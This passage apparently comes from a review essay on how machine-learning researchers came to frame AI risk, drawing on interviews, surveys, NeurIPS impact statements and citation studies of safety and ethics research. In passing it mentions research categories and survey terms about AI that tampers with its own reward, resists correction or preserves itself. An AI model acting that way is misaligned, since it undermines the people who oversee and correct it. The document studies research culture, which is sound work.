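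Gates also found that people at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (the correlation had a magnitude of 0.37 among 67 people). This is some evidence against the idea that only researchers on the margins of the field took the arguments seriously. But the analysis compared many pairs of variables without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some would look related by chance.

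### Why most would not switch topic

Gates asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Of the 55 with a recorded response, 13 were potentially interested and three already worked on it. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive.

Those who declined mostly said it was not their problem, because they had other interests, skills and priorities. Some wanted to see examples in existing systems first, and others felt too far from the forefront of AI to be useful. Gates thought people took the question to be whether they had enough freedom to take on a project close to their current research. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* blamed the way the field pays and rewards scientists for small gains over competitors rather than for understanding how their systems work.

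Researchers who accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested in working on the problem as those who did not. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, 12 of the 37 who had called the argument valid were interested or already working on the problem, as were four of the 13 who had not. Gates tended not to ask the most sceptical people, so those 13 were probably more open-minded than others who did not accept the argument. Still, about two-thirds of those who accepted it did not want to work on the problem, which resembles the 2016 survey's finding that many researchers considered the problem important but not a priority.

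### An interviewer with a view

Gates thought advanced AI would probably arrive within people's lifetimes and that too few researchers were working to make it safe. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) covers 11 of the conversations. In it, Gates compares interviewing to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and attributes some of the interviews' success to being noticeably friendly.

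Gates therefore argued back, which helped draw out people's reasons but makes the counts harder to interpret. When the neuroscientist doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI, Gates brought up the unexpected successes of DeepMind and OpenAI. The neuroscientist called these results extremely impressive but remained sceptical. Someone more anxious to be agreeable might have given in, and the analysis counted a person as accepting an argument after a single concession.

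Gates also skipped questions, sometimes for lack of time and sometimes to avoid frustrating people who had already rejected the arguments. Gates tended not to ask whether people had changed their minds during the interview if they seemed least likely to have done so. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 said they had. One assistant did most of the tagging that turned the conversations into numbers. The tagging was not blind, and Gates did not check all of it.

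### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work.

The yes-or-no question about beliefs did not cover which way they had changed. Of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid, 21 reported a lasting effect, as did 21 of the other 35. Some of the sceptics may have become more worried, while others may have decided that the argument was even weaker than they had thought. By then the interviewees had also seen that spring's new models, and Gates had no comparison group of researchers who had not been interviewed.

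The 12 who took action had either told Gates that they were not interested in alignment research or given no recorded answer, and almost none had heard of alignment before. The email did not ask for details, so their actions may have been modest, such as reading a paper or mentioning the subject to a colleague.

### Which readings researchers liked

Gates and Collin Burns also tested whether written arguments and recorded talks about AI safety appealed to researchers. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, they showed eight introductions to the subject to about 28 randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and a third conference. These researchers rated each introduction from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

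Jacob Steinhardt's essays *More Is Different for AI* came first overall, followed by Gates's Stanford talk and an article by Sam Bowman that urged language-processing researchers to engage with safety. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine* was fifth. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last. Some raters asked for empirical evidence and for material by AI researchers, and some complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

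The ranking partly reflects what the works argued. Readers who discussed *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* on LessWrong pointed out that Steinhardt's essays are easy to agree with because they hardly mention alignment and do not explicitly claim an existential risk. But raters also liked Gates's talk, which was almost entirely about those subjects, so they did not simply prefer works that avoided them. They may have liked the talk because they were interested in what their colleagues thought, or rated it well because they were reluctant to offend the person who was about to pay them.

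The top two, Steinhardt and Gates, averaged 5.7 and 5.4 on the question of liking, each with a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference could easily be chance. All the raters saw the material in the same order and knew who had written it. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anything had changed the raters' minds, so the scores are better evidence of what the raters liked than of what persuaded them.

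### Unfamiliar terms and low concern

After ChatGPT's release, Severin Field used the Gates interviews to design a survey, described in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field had the language model Claude extract objections from 42 of the transcripts, then rewrote the nine main ones as statements for people to rate. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

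Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it at least fairly well.

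Researchers who knew terms like instrumental convergence tended to worry more. Familiarity with that term correlated at −0.30 with agreeing that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks. These correlations are weak, since even the larger one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in answers. The correlation with thinking that researchers should be concerned was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%.

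Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research more than from disagreeing with its premises. That is possible, but people who are already worried are also more likely to look up the literature and learn its terms. Someone's workplace or friends could also make them both more familiar with the research and more worried.

Field's recruitment could have had the same effect. About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge. On the statement about turning AI off, they averaged about 1.2 standard deviations below the academics. If they also scored 1.5 standard deviations higher on familiarity than everyone else, the difference between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.15 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.5 × −1.2), half of what Field found, even if familiarity made no difference within either group.

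Field also ran an experiment that could test whether reading the arguments makes people more worried. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. These included a dramatic essay about near-future AI, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk, and *Of Myths and Moonshine*. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Only 87 people took part, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only the effect of reading one excerpt for a few minutes, which is very different from knowing a subject for years or arguing with Gates for an hour.

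## Counts of papers and the NeurIPS impact statements

Gates and Field asked researchers directly about risk, so participants had to give some answer, whereas someone writing a conference paper could leave the subject out. In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss how their work might affect society, and several teams have since read or counted papers from before and after the change.

### Before the conference asked

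Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers, all published before the new rule, and found that 98 mentioned no possible harm. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, over 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they came across them.

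Nearly all the papers praised performance. The next most common values were generalisation (in 89 papers), building on past work (88), quantitative evidence (85), efficiency (84) and novelty (77). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the readers looked for them.

Performance usually meant accuracy averaged over a dataset, with every example counting equally. The *Gender Shades* audit showed that a face-analysis program can do well by that standard and still fail on a third of darker-skinned women. Generalisation meant doing well on several datasets or tasks, and authors rarely explained why they had chosen them. Efficiency meant needing few resources in only 15% of the papers that cited it as a value. In the others, it mostly meant being able to run larger models on the same hardware.

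Two people reading the same paper agreed 87% of the time about which values it contained. This figure overstates their consistency, because most of the 75 values on their working list were absent from any given paper, and readers counted as agreeing when neither marked a value. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45 for values and 0.79 for judgements about harm.

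The choice of papers matters more, because a heavily cited paper is often a general method that thousands of people use, and its authors may have no particular application in mind. But some of the 100 papers had obvious dangers. Those on recognising people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video discussed harm no more than the rest did. Companies may have partly influenced this, since the share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% in 2008–2009 to 55% in 2018–2019. Birhane and colleagues did not test whether those authors were less willing to discuss harm.

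*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a similar idea to many more papers by using a program to identify the values. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it missed values authors expressed indirectly. Authors are also unlikely to mention drawbacks in an abstract.

### The 2020 rule

In 2018 Brent Hecht and colleagues proposed that peer reviewers expect authors to discuss the good and bad effects of their work. NeurIPS tried this two years later, when its *Call For Papers* (2020) required "a statement of the potential broader impact" of each submission, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society, positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and researchers submitting very theoretical work could write that it did not apply to them.

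The impact statement requirement was milder than the measure that 59% of researchers had supported in the 2019 survey, which was for institutions to review potentially harmful work before publication. But it applied to everyone who submitted a paper, so people who had never attended a fairness or safety workshop now had to write about the consequences of their research.

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was an attempt, and read the 361 shorter ones to see which authors had opted out. They counted 185 opt-outs, or 10% of the papers. Seventy-four of the short statements were ambiguous, and the 185 include 45 of them. The share would fall to 7% if none of the ambiguous statements were counted as opt-outs, and rise to 11% if all of them were.

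Researchers in theory and optimisation opted out most often, at about 25%, compared with 2% for applications. About three-quarters of the theorists therefore wrote a statement even though the organisers had excused them. The contrast with the 98 papers in which Birhane and colleagues found no mention of possible harms is striking, even allowing for the different samples and for statements that mentioned only benefits. Researchers' beliefs can hardly have changed that much in a year or two. They probably left harms out of the earlier papers more because papers weren't expected to discuss them than because they couldn't imagine any.

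Most researchers wrote little about the possible impact of their work, and the median statement had 138 words. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed NeurIPS authors for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020). According to Ashurst and colleagues, the vast majority of those surveyed had spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half had spent less than one. Still, 16% had asked someone else for help, and some supporters of the rule thought the most valuable part was having to think about the impact of their research.

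The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the GPT-3 paper, whose authors included Dario Amodei. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some authors had joined the paper mainly to do that analysis.

### Which harms the authors named

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and sorted the contents into themes. Ashurst and colleagues report the shares for six of these, and also counted words in all 1,898 statements:

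| Theme | Share of the 300 statements | Related words in all statements |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | 884 (bias, biases, fairness) |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | 865 (robust, robustness, adversarial) |
| Privacy | 19% | 403 (privacy) |
| Environment | 10% | none among the 30 commonest |
| Interpretability | 10% | none among the 30 commonest |
| Labour | 6% | none among the 30 commonest |

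Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 most common words that they considered relevant to society. "Safety" ranked last, with 202 uses, so words such as "unemployment" or "extinction" must have been rarer.

The three leading themes are too close together to rank with confidence in a sample of 300, but the gap between them and labour is much larger. Researchers could have mentioned jobs in one sentence, without a benchmark or a method, but only about one in 16 did. One reason may be that the organisers asked about the effects of each paper, not of AI in general. Someone who fears mass unemployment or human extinction may see no connection between that fear and a slightly faster way of training a classifier. Some authors narrowed the question further by considering only immediate effects, such as those within six months.

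The word counts are a poor guide to how worried people were. An author who calls a method "robust" is usually praising it, and "adversarial" is also part of the name of a popular technique for generating images. Nanayakkara and colleagues avoided some of these problems by reading the statements, but a theme could still include both benefits and harms.

Ashurst and colleagues tried to measure the balance between positive and negative effects by counting words. On average, "positive" and its synonyms appeared 4.6 times per statement, and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times. They call this a crude proxy, because an author may present a medical use as a benefit without using any of these words. Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same tendency by reading the statements. Some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly.

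### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. The new programme chairs explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. Authors now had to fill in a checklist, with a question about whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection. Any discussion had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine, but authors could use the extra page for another experiment.

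Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, used a program to search the 2021 NeurIPS papers for phrases like "societal impact" and found them in 768 papers, or 32.9%. They also read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no such discussion in them. That sample is too small to rule out discussions in as many as 22% of the unmatched papers, which would bring the true share close to half. Even so, many authors evidently stopped writing about consequences as soon as they could.

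Researchers who continued to write impact statements often attributed the danger to something outside their own work. Liu and colleagues read a random sample of 231 statements. In 33, the researchers wrote about malicious users, and in 23 they blamed biased data or a flawed model that someone else might supply. In 41, they warned against using the method for the wrong task or outside its intended conditions. In 18, they said that theoretical work had no effect on society. They proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 26, and in five they had put one into practice.

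The harms were rather generic. The same few examples recurred, chiefly faked videos, fake news and surveillance, though one paper raised biochemical weapons. An author who names a harm but leaves both its cause and its remedy to other people gives machine learning researchers nothing to work on, though it is hard to blame someone who has improved an image generator for not knowing who will misuse it.

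The conference also sent some papers to ethics reviewers. In a retrospective on the 2021 process, NeurIPS reported that the reviewers often raised concerns about realistic fake content and biometric surveillance. The chairs accepted a small number of papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers had already claimed the power to reject papers on such grounds in the 2020 call for papers, although Liu and colleagues describe it as new in 2021.

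Other conferences borrowed parts of the system. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) cites CVPR, the main computer vision conference, which in 2022 "strongly encourage[d]" authors to discuss ethical and social consequences. Such policies gave researchers more occasions to mention harm, but seldom much reason to study it. At NeurIPS 2020, authors chose social aspects of machine learning as the main category for only 77 papers, or 4%. The organisers defined this category as AI safety, fairness, accountability and privacy. The true share was probably a little higher, because they also listed fairness under applications.

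### Two vocabularies, and perhaps two networks

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far safety research and ethics research had become separate fields. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and FAccT. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were not mainly about either subject.

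The second step was necessary because the keywords were unreliable. On papers the team had labelled by hand, the search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but false alarms made up 41% and 56%, respectively, of either its matches or its decisions on unrelated material. The language model removed most of these, leaving 6,442 papers. They made up about 7% of the NeurIPS papers and 5% of the ICML papers, fairly close to the 4% from authors' own categories.

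The keyword lists combine the four framings into two categories, safety and ethics. The safety list includes "existential risk" as well as "distributional shift" and "out-of-distribution", so a paper about blurred photographs and one about human extinction can both count as safety. The ethics list includes both "job automation" and "racial bias". The study therefore cannot show whether people who worked on robustness distanced themselves from people who worried about extinction, or whether anyone who studied jobs also studied fairness.

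Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out those with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community, and conclude that the two communities are deeply insular.

Some of that insularity comes from how they labelled people. An author counts as "pure safety" if all of the author's papers matched only safety keywords, and as "pure ethics" if they all matched only ethics keywords. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore cannot have written a paper together, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Anyone who crossed over was labelled "mixed", a group that made up 51% of the authors in the network.

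Meaningless labels would produce a similar effect. Suppose someone tosses a coin to label every paper red or blue, and two researchers have each written two papers, one of them jointly. Each researcher's other paper has an even chance of matching the joint one, so each is equally likely to be pure or mixed. They end up in the same category half the time. Two strangers with two papers each would match with a probability of only

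¼ × ¼ + ¼ × ¼ + ½ × ½ = 3/8

because each is pure red or pure blue a quarter of the time and mixed half the time. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling removes this built-in resemblance as well as any real preference for one's own kind. The test cannot tell them apart.

Their other measurements suggest a weaker divide. Five or fewer co-author links connected 23.6% of safety pairs, 16.9% of mixed pairs, and 15.0% of ethics pairs. Ethics researchers were thus slightly less likely to be connected this closely to one another than to safety researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two sides, and still on 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of that concentration seems to come from a few people having a great many co-authors.

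The small overlap in keywords is probably better evidence of separate fields than the 83.1% figure. The analysis pools everything from 2020 to 2025, so none of these results describes the years before ChatGPT separately. It also begins after fairness researchers had set up their conference and safety researchers their workshops, so it cannot show when the two groups separated.

### What journals and conferences called safety

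Most of the papers reviewed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) date from before ChatGPT or soon after it, because the search closed on 1 November 2023 and papers usually take months to reach print. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wanted to know whether peer-reviewed work on AI safety was about existential risk, as much of the public debate by then assumed.

They searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". To catch influential work outside the databases, they also followed citations from 11 well-known papers, including Amodei and colleagues' five problems and Russell and colleagues' research priorities. From the resulting 2,783 papers, they kept 383 that were mainly about AI, gave a clear need for safe algorithms as a motive, and had lessons beyond one narrow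 application.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight kinds of risk, from the most to the least common:

1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including systems that nobody can interpret
3. badly specified systems
4. lack of control over what a system does
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, such as a machine that tampers with its own reward

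The last group includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on machines that modify themselves or resist correction. Most of the other research concerned failures that engineers could already produce in a laboratory. A typical problem was a classifier that learned badly when some of its training labels were wrong.

The search terms helped to produce this result. Statisticians used "robust" long before AI safety researchers did, so searching for it also finds papers on handling outliers by people who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The requirement that a paper mention a need for safe algorithms would have removed some of these, but noise and outliers still ranked first. The review shows that peer-reviewed safety research was largely about present-day technical failures. It provides little evidence of how much work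 there was on discrimination or jobs, because the search terms did not include "fair", "bias" or "employment".

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have good evidence that the published field was much broader than existential risk. Their classification is weaker evidence of what researchers feared, because it sorts papers by the problem each one addressed. A researcher could study unsafe exploration because a cleaning robot might electrocute itself, because a far more capable machine might one day do something worse, or for both reasons.

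### Work that the counts missed

Researchers who wanted to persuade conference reviewers had good reason not to mention their concern about more distant risks. The 2016 workshops on reliable machine learning had already attracted papers on value learning and off switches under that neutral label. A word-counting program will classify such papers as reliability research. Once the word "safety" attracts money or readers, researchers without that concern can also start using it, and the program will count their papers as safety research.

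Much of the writing about existential risk also appeared in places that neither large count covered. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where some communities did much of their discussion. They did include Amodei and colleagues' preprint as one of the starting points for their review. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints altogether, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. These choices make sense for a study of peer-reviewed research, but they exclude more of the work on existential risk than of the work on fairness, which had its own peer-reviewed conference.

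Rejected papers are missing as well. Authors submitted over 9,400 papers to NeurIPS in 2020, so the 1,898 published statements cover about a fifth of them. In 2021, the conference did not publish the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers. The counts also leave out any project that someone abandoned because it seemed too dangerous.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined text with conversation to address the limits of text alone. They used a computer model to find the main topics in millions of news articles and social media posts about AI, then discussed the topics with 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Among other things, the professionals found it difficult to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society. An author with the same difficulty might have written only a sentence about malicious users in an impact statement.

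## Explanations for why framings spread or stalled

Paper counts show which dangers researchers wrote about, but not why they chose them. Researchers discussed autonomous weapons and job losses a great deal, but neither became a large technical field. Both are therefore good tests of the simplest explanation, that researchers worked on whatever worried them most.

### Why concern was not enough

More researchers took a stand against autonomous weapons than against most other dangers. Thousands signed the 2015 letter, and in the 2019 survey many said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation worked on such weapons.

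Researchers who wanted to ban autonomous weapons had little to build. Making a drone better at telling soldiers from civilians may prevent some deaths, but it also makes the drone more attractive to armies. The main contribution these researchers could make professionally was to refuse the work. Researchers concerned about job losses faced a similar problem, since the remedies were up to employers and governments.

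A framing that stalls as a research field can still succeed as a campaign. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) lists open letters, new research centres and the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Over a dozen other sets of principles followed.

### Visible harm

Research on AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to do visible, documented harm, according to Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) in *Studying People to Study AI*. This fits the timing of fairness research reasonably well. ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS in May 2016, and the field had its own conference less than two years later. The explanation also fits the slower spread of the existential risk framing, since nobody could point to a case of such harm.

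Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient for a framing to spread. Research on adversarial examples flourished for years without a convincing case of a real attacker who needed to make such tiny changes to inputs. Self-service machines had been publicly replacing cashiers, but nobody founded a machine learning conference on job displacement.

The order of events also fits this explanation poorly. The COMPAS dispute sped up fairness research, but the field already had papers and a workshop by then. The harm was hard to see in individual cases, because a defendant sees only one score and a rejected borrower only one decision. The pattern became visible only after ProPublica compared thousands of cases, so some of the apparent effect of visible harm came from measuring it.

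### A score that researchers could improve

If measurement determined which framings spread, a danger should have spread once researchers could express it as an error rate and reduce that rate. Adversarial robustness and fairness fit this explanation. So do weapons and job loss, which had no such measure and stalled. The parts of existential risk that reached the conferences were mostly those that researchers could study through a small, testable substitute, such as a robot that might break a vase.

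Framings spread when they came with a number that researchers could improve through good technical work. The job-loss framing had a well-known number, Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, but better programs were more likely to raise it than to lower it.

Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint about AI ethics, the "scoping argument". Engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. This difficulty may help explain why fairness entered machine learning as a set of formulas and not as a criticism of courts or banks. But the argument only concerns what engineers can readily use, and a recommendation can be correct even if it is hard to program.

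Some later evidence suggests the same preference. Bo's team surveyed 93 people who worked on AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than others did, and one interviewee complained that people "have this obsession with a single metric". The team recruited mainly through one conference in 2026, so the results are little direct evidence about 2015.

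Interest in a problem may also have led researchers to find measures for it. The organisers of the 2014 fairness workshop asked what formal properties would be meaningful, which suggests that researchers took up fairness before they had settled on measures. With enough interest, perhaps someone would have found a usable measure of AI's effect on jobs too.

Measurement explains less about the later growth of fairness research. The FAccT conference kept growing as it added tracks for law, social science and the humanities, where authors had no score to improve, though by then the field had its own reviewers.

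### Careers and reviewers

A researcher might care about a danger and see a way to measure it, but still avoid studying it because reviewers would find the subject strange. The 2021 safety agenda was written for academic readers, and its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, wrote with Thomas Woodside (2022) that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. At least some of the agenda's restraint was therefore a choice about presentation.

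In an earlier post in the same series, the two wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were generally "toxic words" among machine learning researchers, who often dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They partly blamed safety researchers, who in their view had complained a lot and contributed few good papers. But they thought "safety" was becoming more respectable because people associated it with reliability and adversarial robustness. Hendrycks had gone through the 2021 NeurIPS papers by hand and judged about 2% of them to be related to safety.

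They also gave figures that show why a young researcher would be cautious about choosing a topic that reviewers may dislike. By their estimate, a typical doctoral student at a top university leads about two papers at leading conferences in five or six years, so one rejection can mean losing a large part of a doctorate's work. Acceptance is unpredictable even for conventional work. In 2014 NIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers independently, and each rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted.

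A reader objected that surveys showed more sympathy than this description suggested, since most respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey had called Russell's problem important. An author replied that the description came from Hendrycks's own, more recent experience, and that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. The author also pointed out that most of those respondents had not considered the problem a priority.

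That is a reasonable answer about 2016, but Hendrycks and Woodside had also said that personal impressions were the best evidence available because nobody had surveyed experts on safety for a while. But the 2019 survey had found clear support for giving safety research more priority, and AI Impacts found the same in the summer of 2022. "Toxic" is probably too strong for what most researchers privately thought. It may still describe what they said to one another, since approving of a subject in an anonymous questionnaire carried little risk. When Gates asked interviewees whether they would work on alignment themselves, most said no.

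David Krueger, who has long worked on existential risk from AI, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the term "AI safety" caught on around 2015 in what looked like an effort to legitimise work on existential risk by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. This is one participant's interpretation, but it is consistent with the 2016 workshops on "reliable machine learning" that accepted papers on off switches. The broad label also attracted researchers with no particular interest in extinction, and others then popularised "AI existential safety" to distinguish work on existential risk again.

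Career incentives explain why a topic stays unpopular better than they explain how it becomes popular. Fairness was also a marginal topic in 2014, and its researchers responded by starting their own conference. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that AI safety still had no independent conference, although NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI regularly included workshops and panels on it. One reason may be that people who worried about existential risk had found other ways to support their work.

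### Money and institutions

In August 2015, GiveWell put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had just given the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute to researchers, about five years of the two institutes' combined budgets. In 2016, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and donors concerned about existential risk paid for workshops and surveys.

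This is roughly what one would expect if funding mattered, though its effect is hard to separate from that of publicity. Burden and colleagues suggest that the attention Bostrom's *Superintelligence* received may have helped both research and funding grow.

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, funded by Musk's gift, also invited work on forecasting the labour market, on employment policy, on how a society with few jobs could flourish, and on whether to ban some kinds of autonomous weapons. Neither jobs nor weapons became a large technical field as a result. This is an imperfect test of whether funding helps a framing spread, because one round of grants shared among many topics is not the same as a decade of support. GiveWell, whose staff were then developing what became Open Philanthropy, had not looked closely at unemployment from AI, so a lack of committed donors may also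 have held back work on jobs.

Donors helped support a separate community concerned with existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that this community grew out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge.

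They examine four places where it did so: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their illustration, a computer science student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career in AI safety, gets a job building language models and follows new research on the community's forums, all without needing a NeurIPS reviewer's approval.

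This helps explain how existential risk could gain organisations and careers while so few conference papers mentioned it. AI Impacts' surveys and the prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop fit this pattern. That year the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the network a large amount of money. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt, but the community survived.

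Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community closely and leave parallel ones aside. They therefore cannot show that forums and prizes caused its framing to spread, since fairness researchers also had networks, mentors and sponsors. Much of the influence Ahmed and colleagues describe also dates from 2022 or later.

The separation had a disadvantage, in that the institutions that helped the framing grow may also have slowed its acceptance elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave Krueger for not publishing at machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy. Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the community to how people feel about someone "trying to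 recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so the criticism is at least not coming from a rival.

Companies were the other major source of money. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. They make this argument in the introduction to a journal issue discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In the best-known case, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

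The paper nevertheless appeared at FAccT three months later. *Gender Shades*, which criticised a Microsoft product, had also come out while Gebru worked at Microsoft. Companies could evidently punish their own staff for criticism, but they could not keep it out of a conference whose reviewers mostly worked elsewhere. Corporate influence better explains why company researchers did not write certain papers, though nobody can count how many went unwritten.

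### The standing of the people making the case

Most of the people who made AI risk famous in 2014 were not AI researchers. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, calls them "expanding experts", people with undeniable achievements in other fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Galanos traces their warnings from the press into EU, British and US government documents between 2014 and 2018, and finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

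Existential risk did best where fame counts most, as we would expect if prestige drives attention. *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), a study of Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018, found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this became common after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking both gave their warnings.

The outsiders' fame had much less effect on researchers. Baum (2016) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that many people in AI had reacted badly to the focus on superintelligence. The outsiders did annoy some researchers into joining the public debate at the 2015 NIPS symposium. Hawking and Musk also signed the letter against autonomous weapons, but their support did not turn that subject into a technical field either.

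Galanos's claim about absent experts needs some qualification. Russell, Horvitz and Dietterich were publicly arguing about the risks by 2015, and *Activism by the AI Community* credits AI researchers with contributing to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. The two accounts cover different documents and may define "expert" differently. The order of events also doesn't establish that a celebrity's warning caused the minister's report that followed it.

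An advocate's standing in the field also seems to have helped get researchers to consider an argument, though it did not necessarily get them to change topic. Russell's textbook made it hard to dismiss him as someone who did not understand AI, and AI Impacts chose his version of the argument for its surveys. But few respondents in 2016 ranked work on his problem above other work in AI.

### "Near-term" against "long-term"

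By 2016 some researchers thought the framings were competing for the same attention. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum, 2018). Some people on the other side replied that a threat to all of humanity mattered far more than any present problem. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Baum thought it was more useful to divide people who build AI for intellectual reasons from people who build it to benefit society, since presentists and futurists could both belong to the second group.

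Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that the two sides needed each other. They said that policies and collaborations developed for present problems could shape long-term outcomes, and that long-range forecasting could help people working on privacy or bias.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused much of the trouble, because they combined four separate choices:

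- **capabilities**: whether to study existing systems or much more advanced ones
- **impacts**: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future
- **certainty**: whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones
- **extremity**: whether to study harms of any size or concentrate on the largest

Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers would neglect the long-term impacts of near-term capabilities because neither camp claimed them. For example, a bank's loan program is existing technology, but if it keeps people in one neighbourhood from buying homes, their families may be poorer for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work in this area, so their map was also an argument for what they were already doing.

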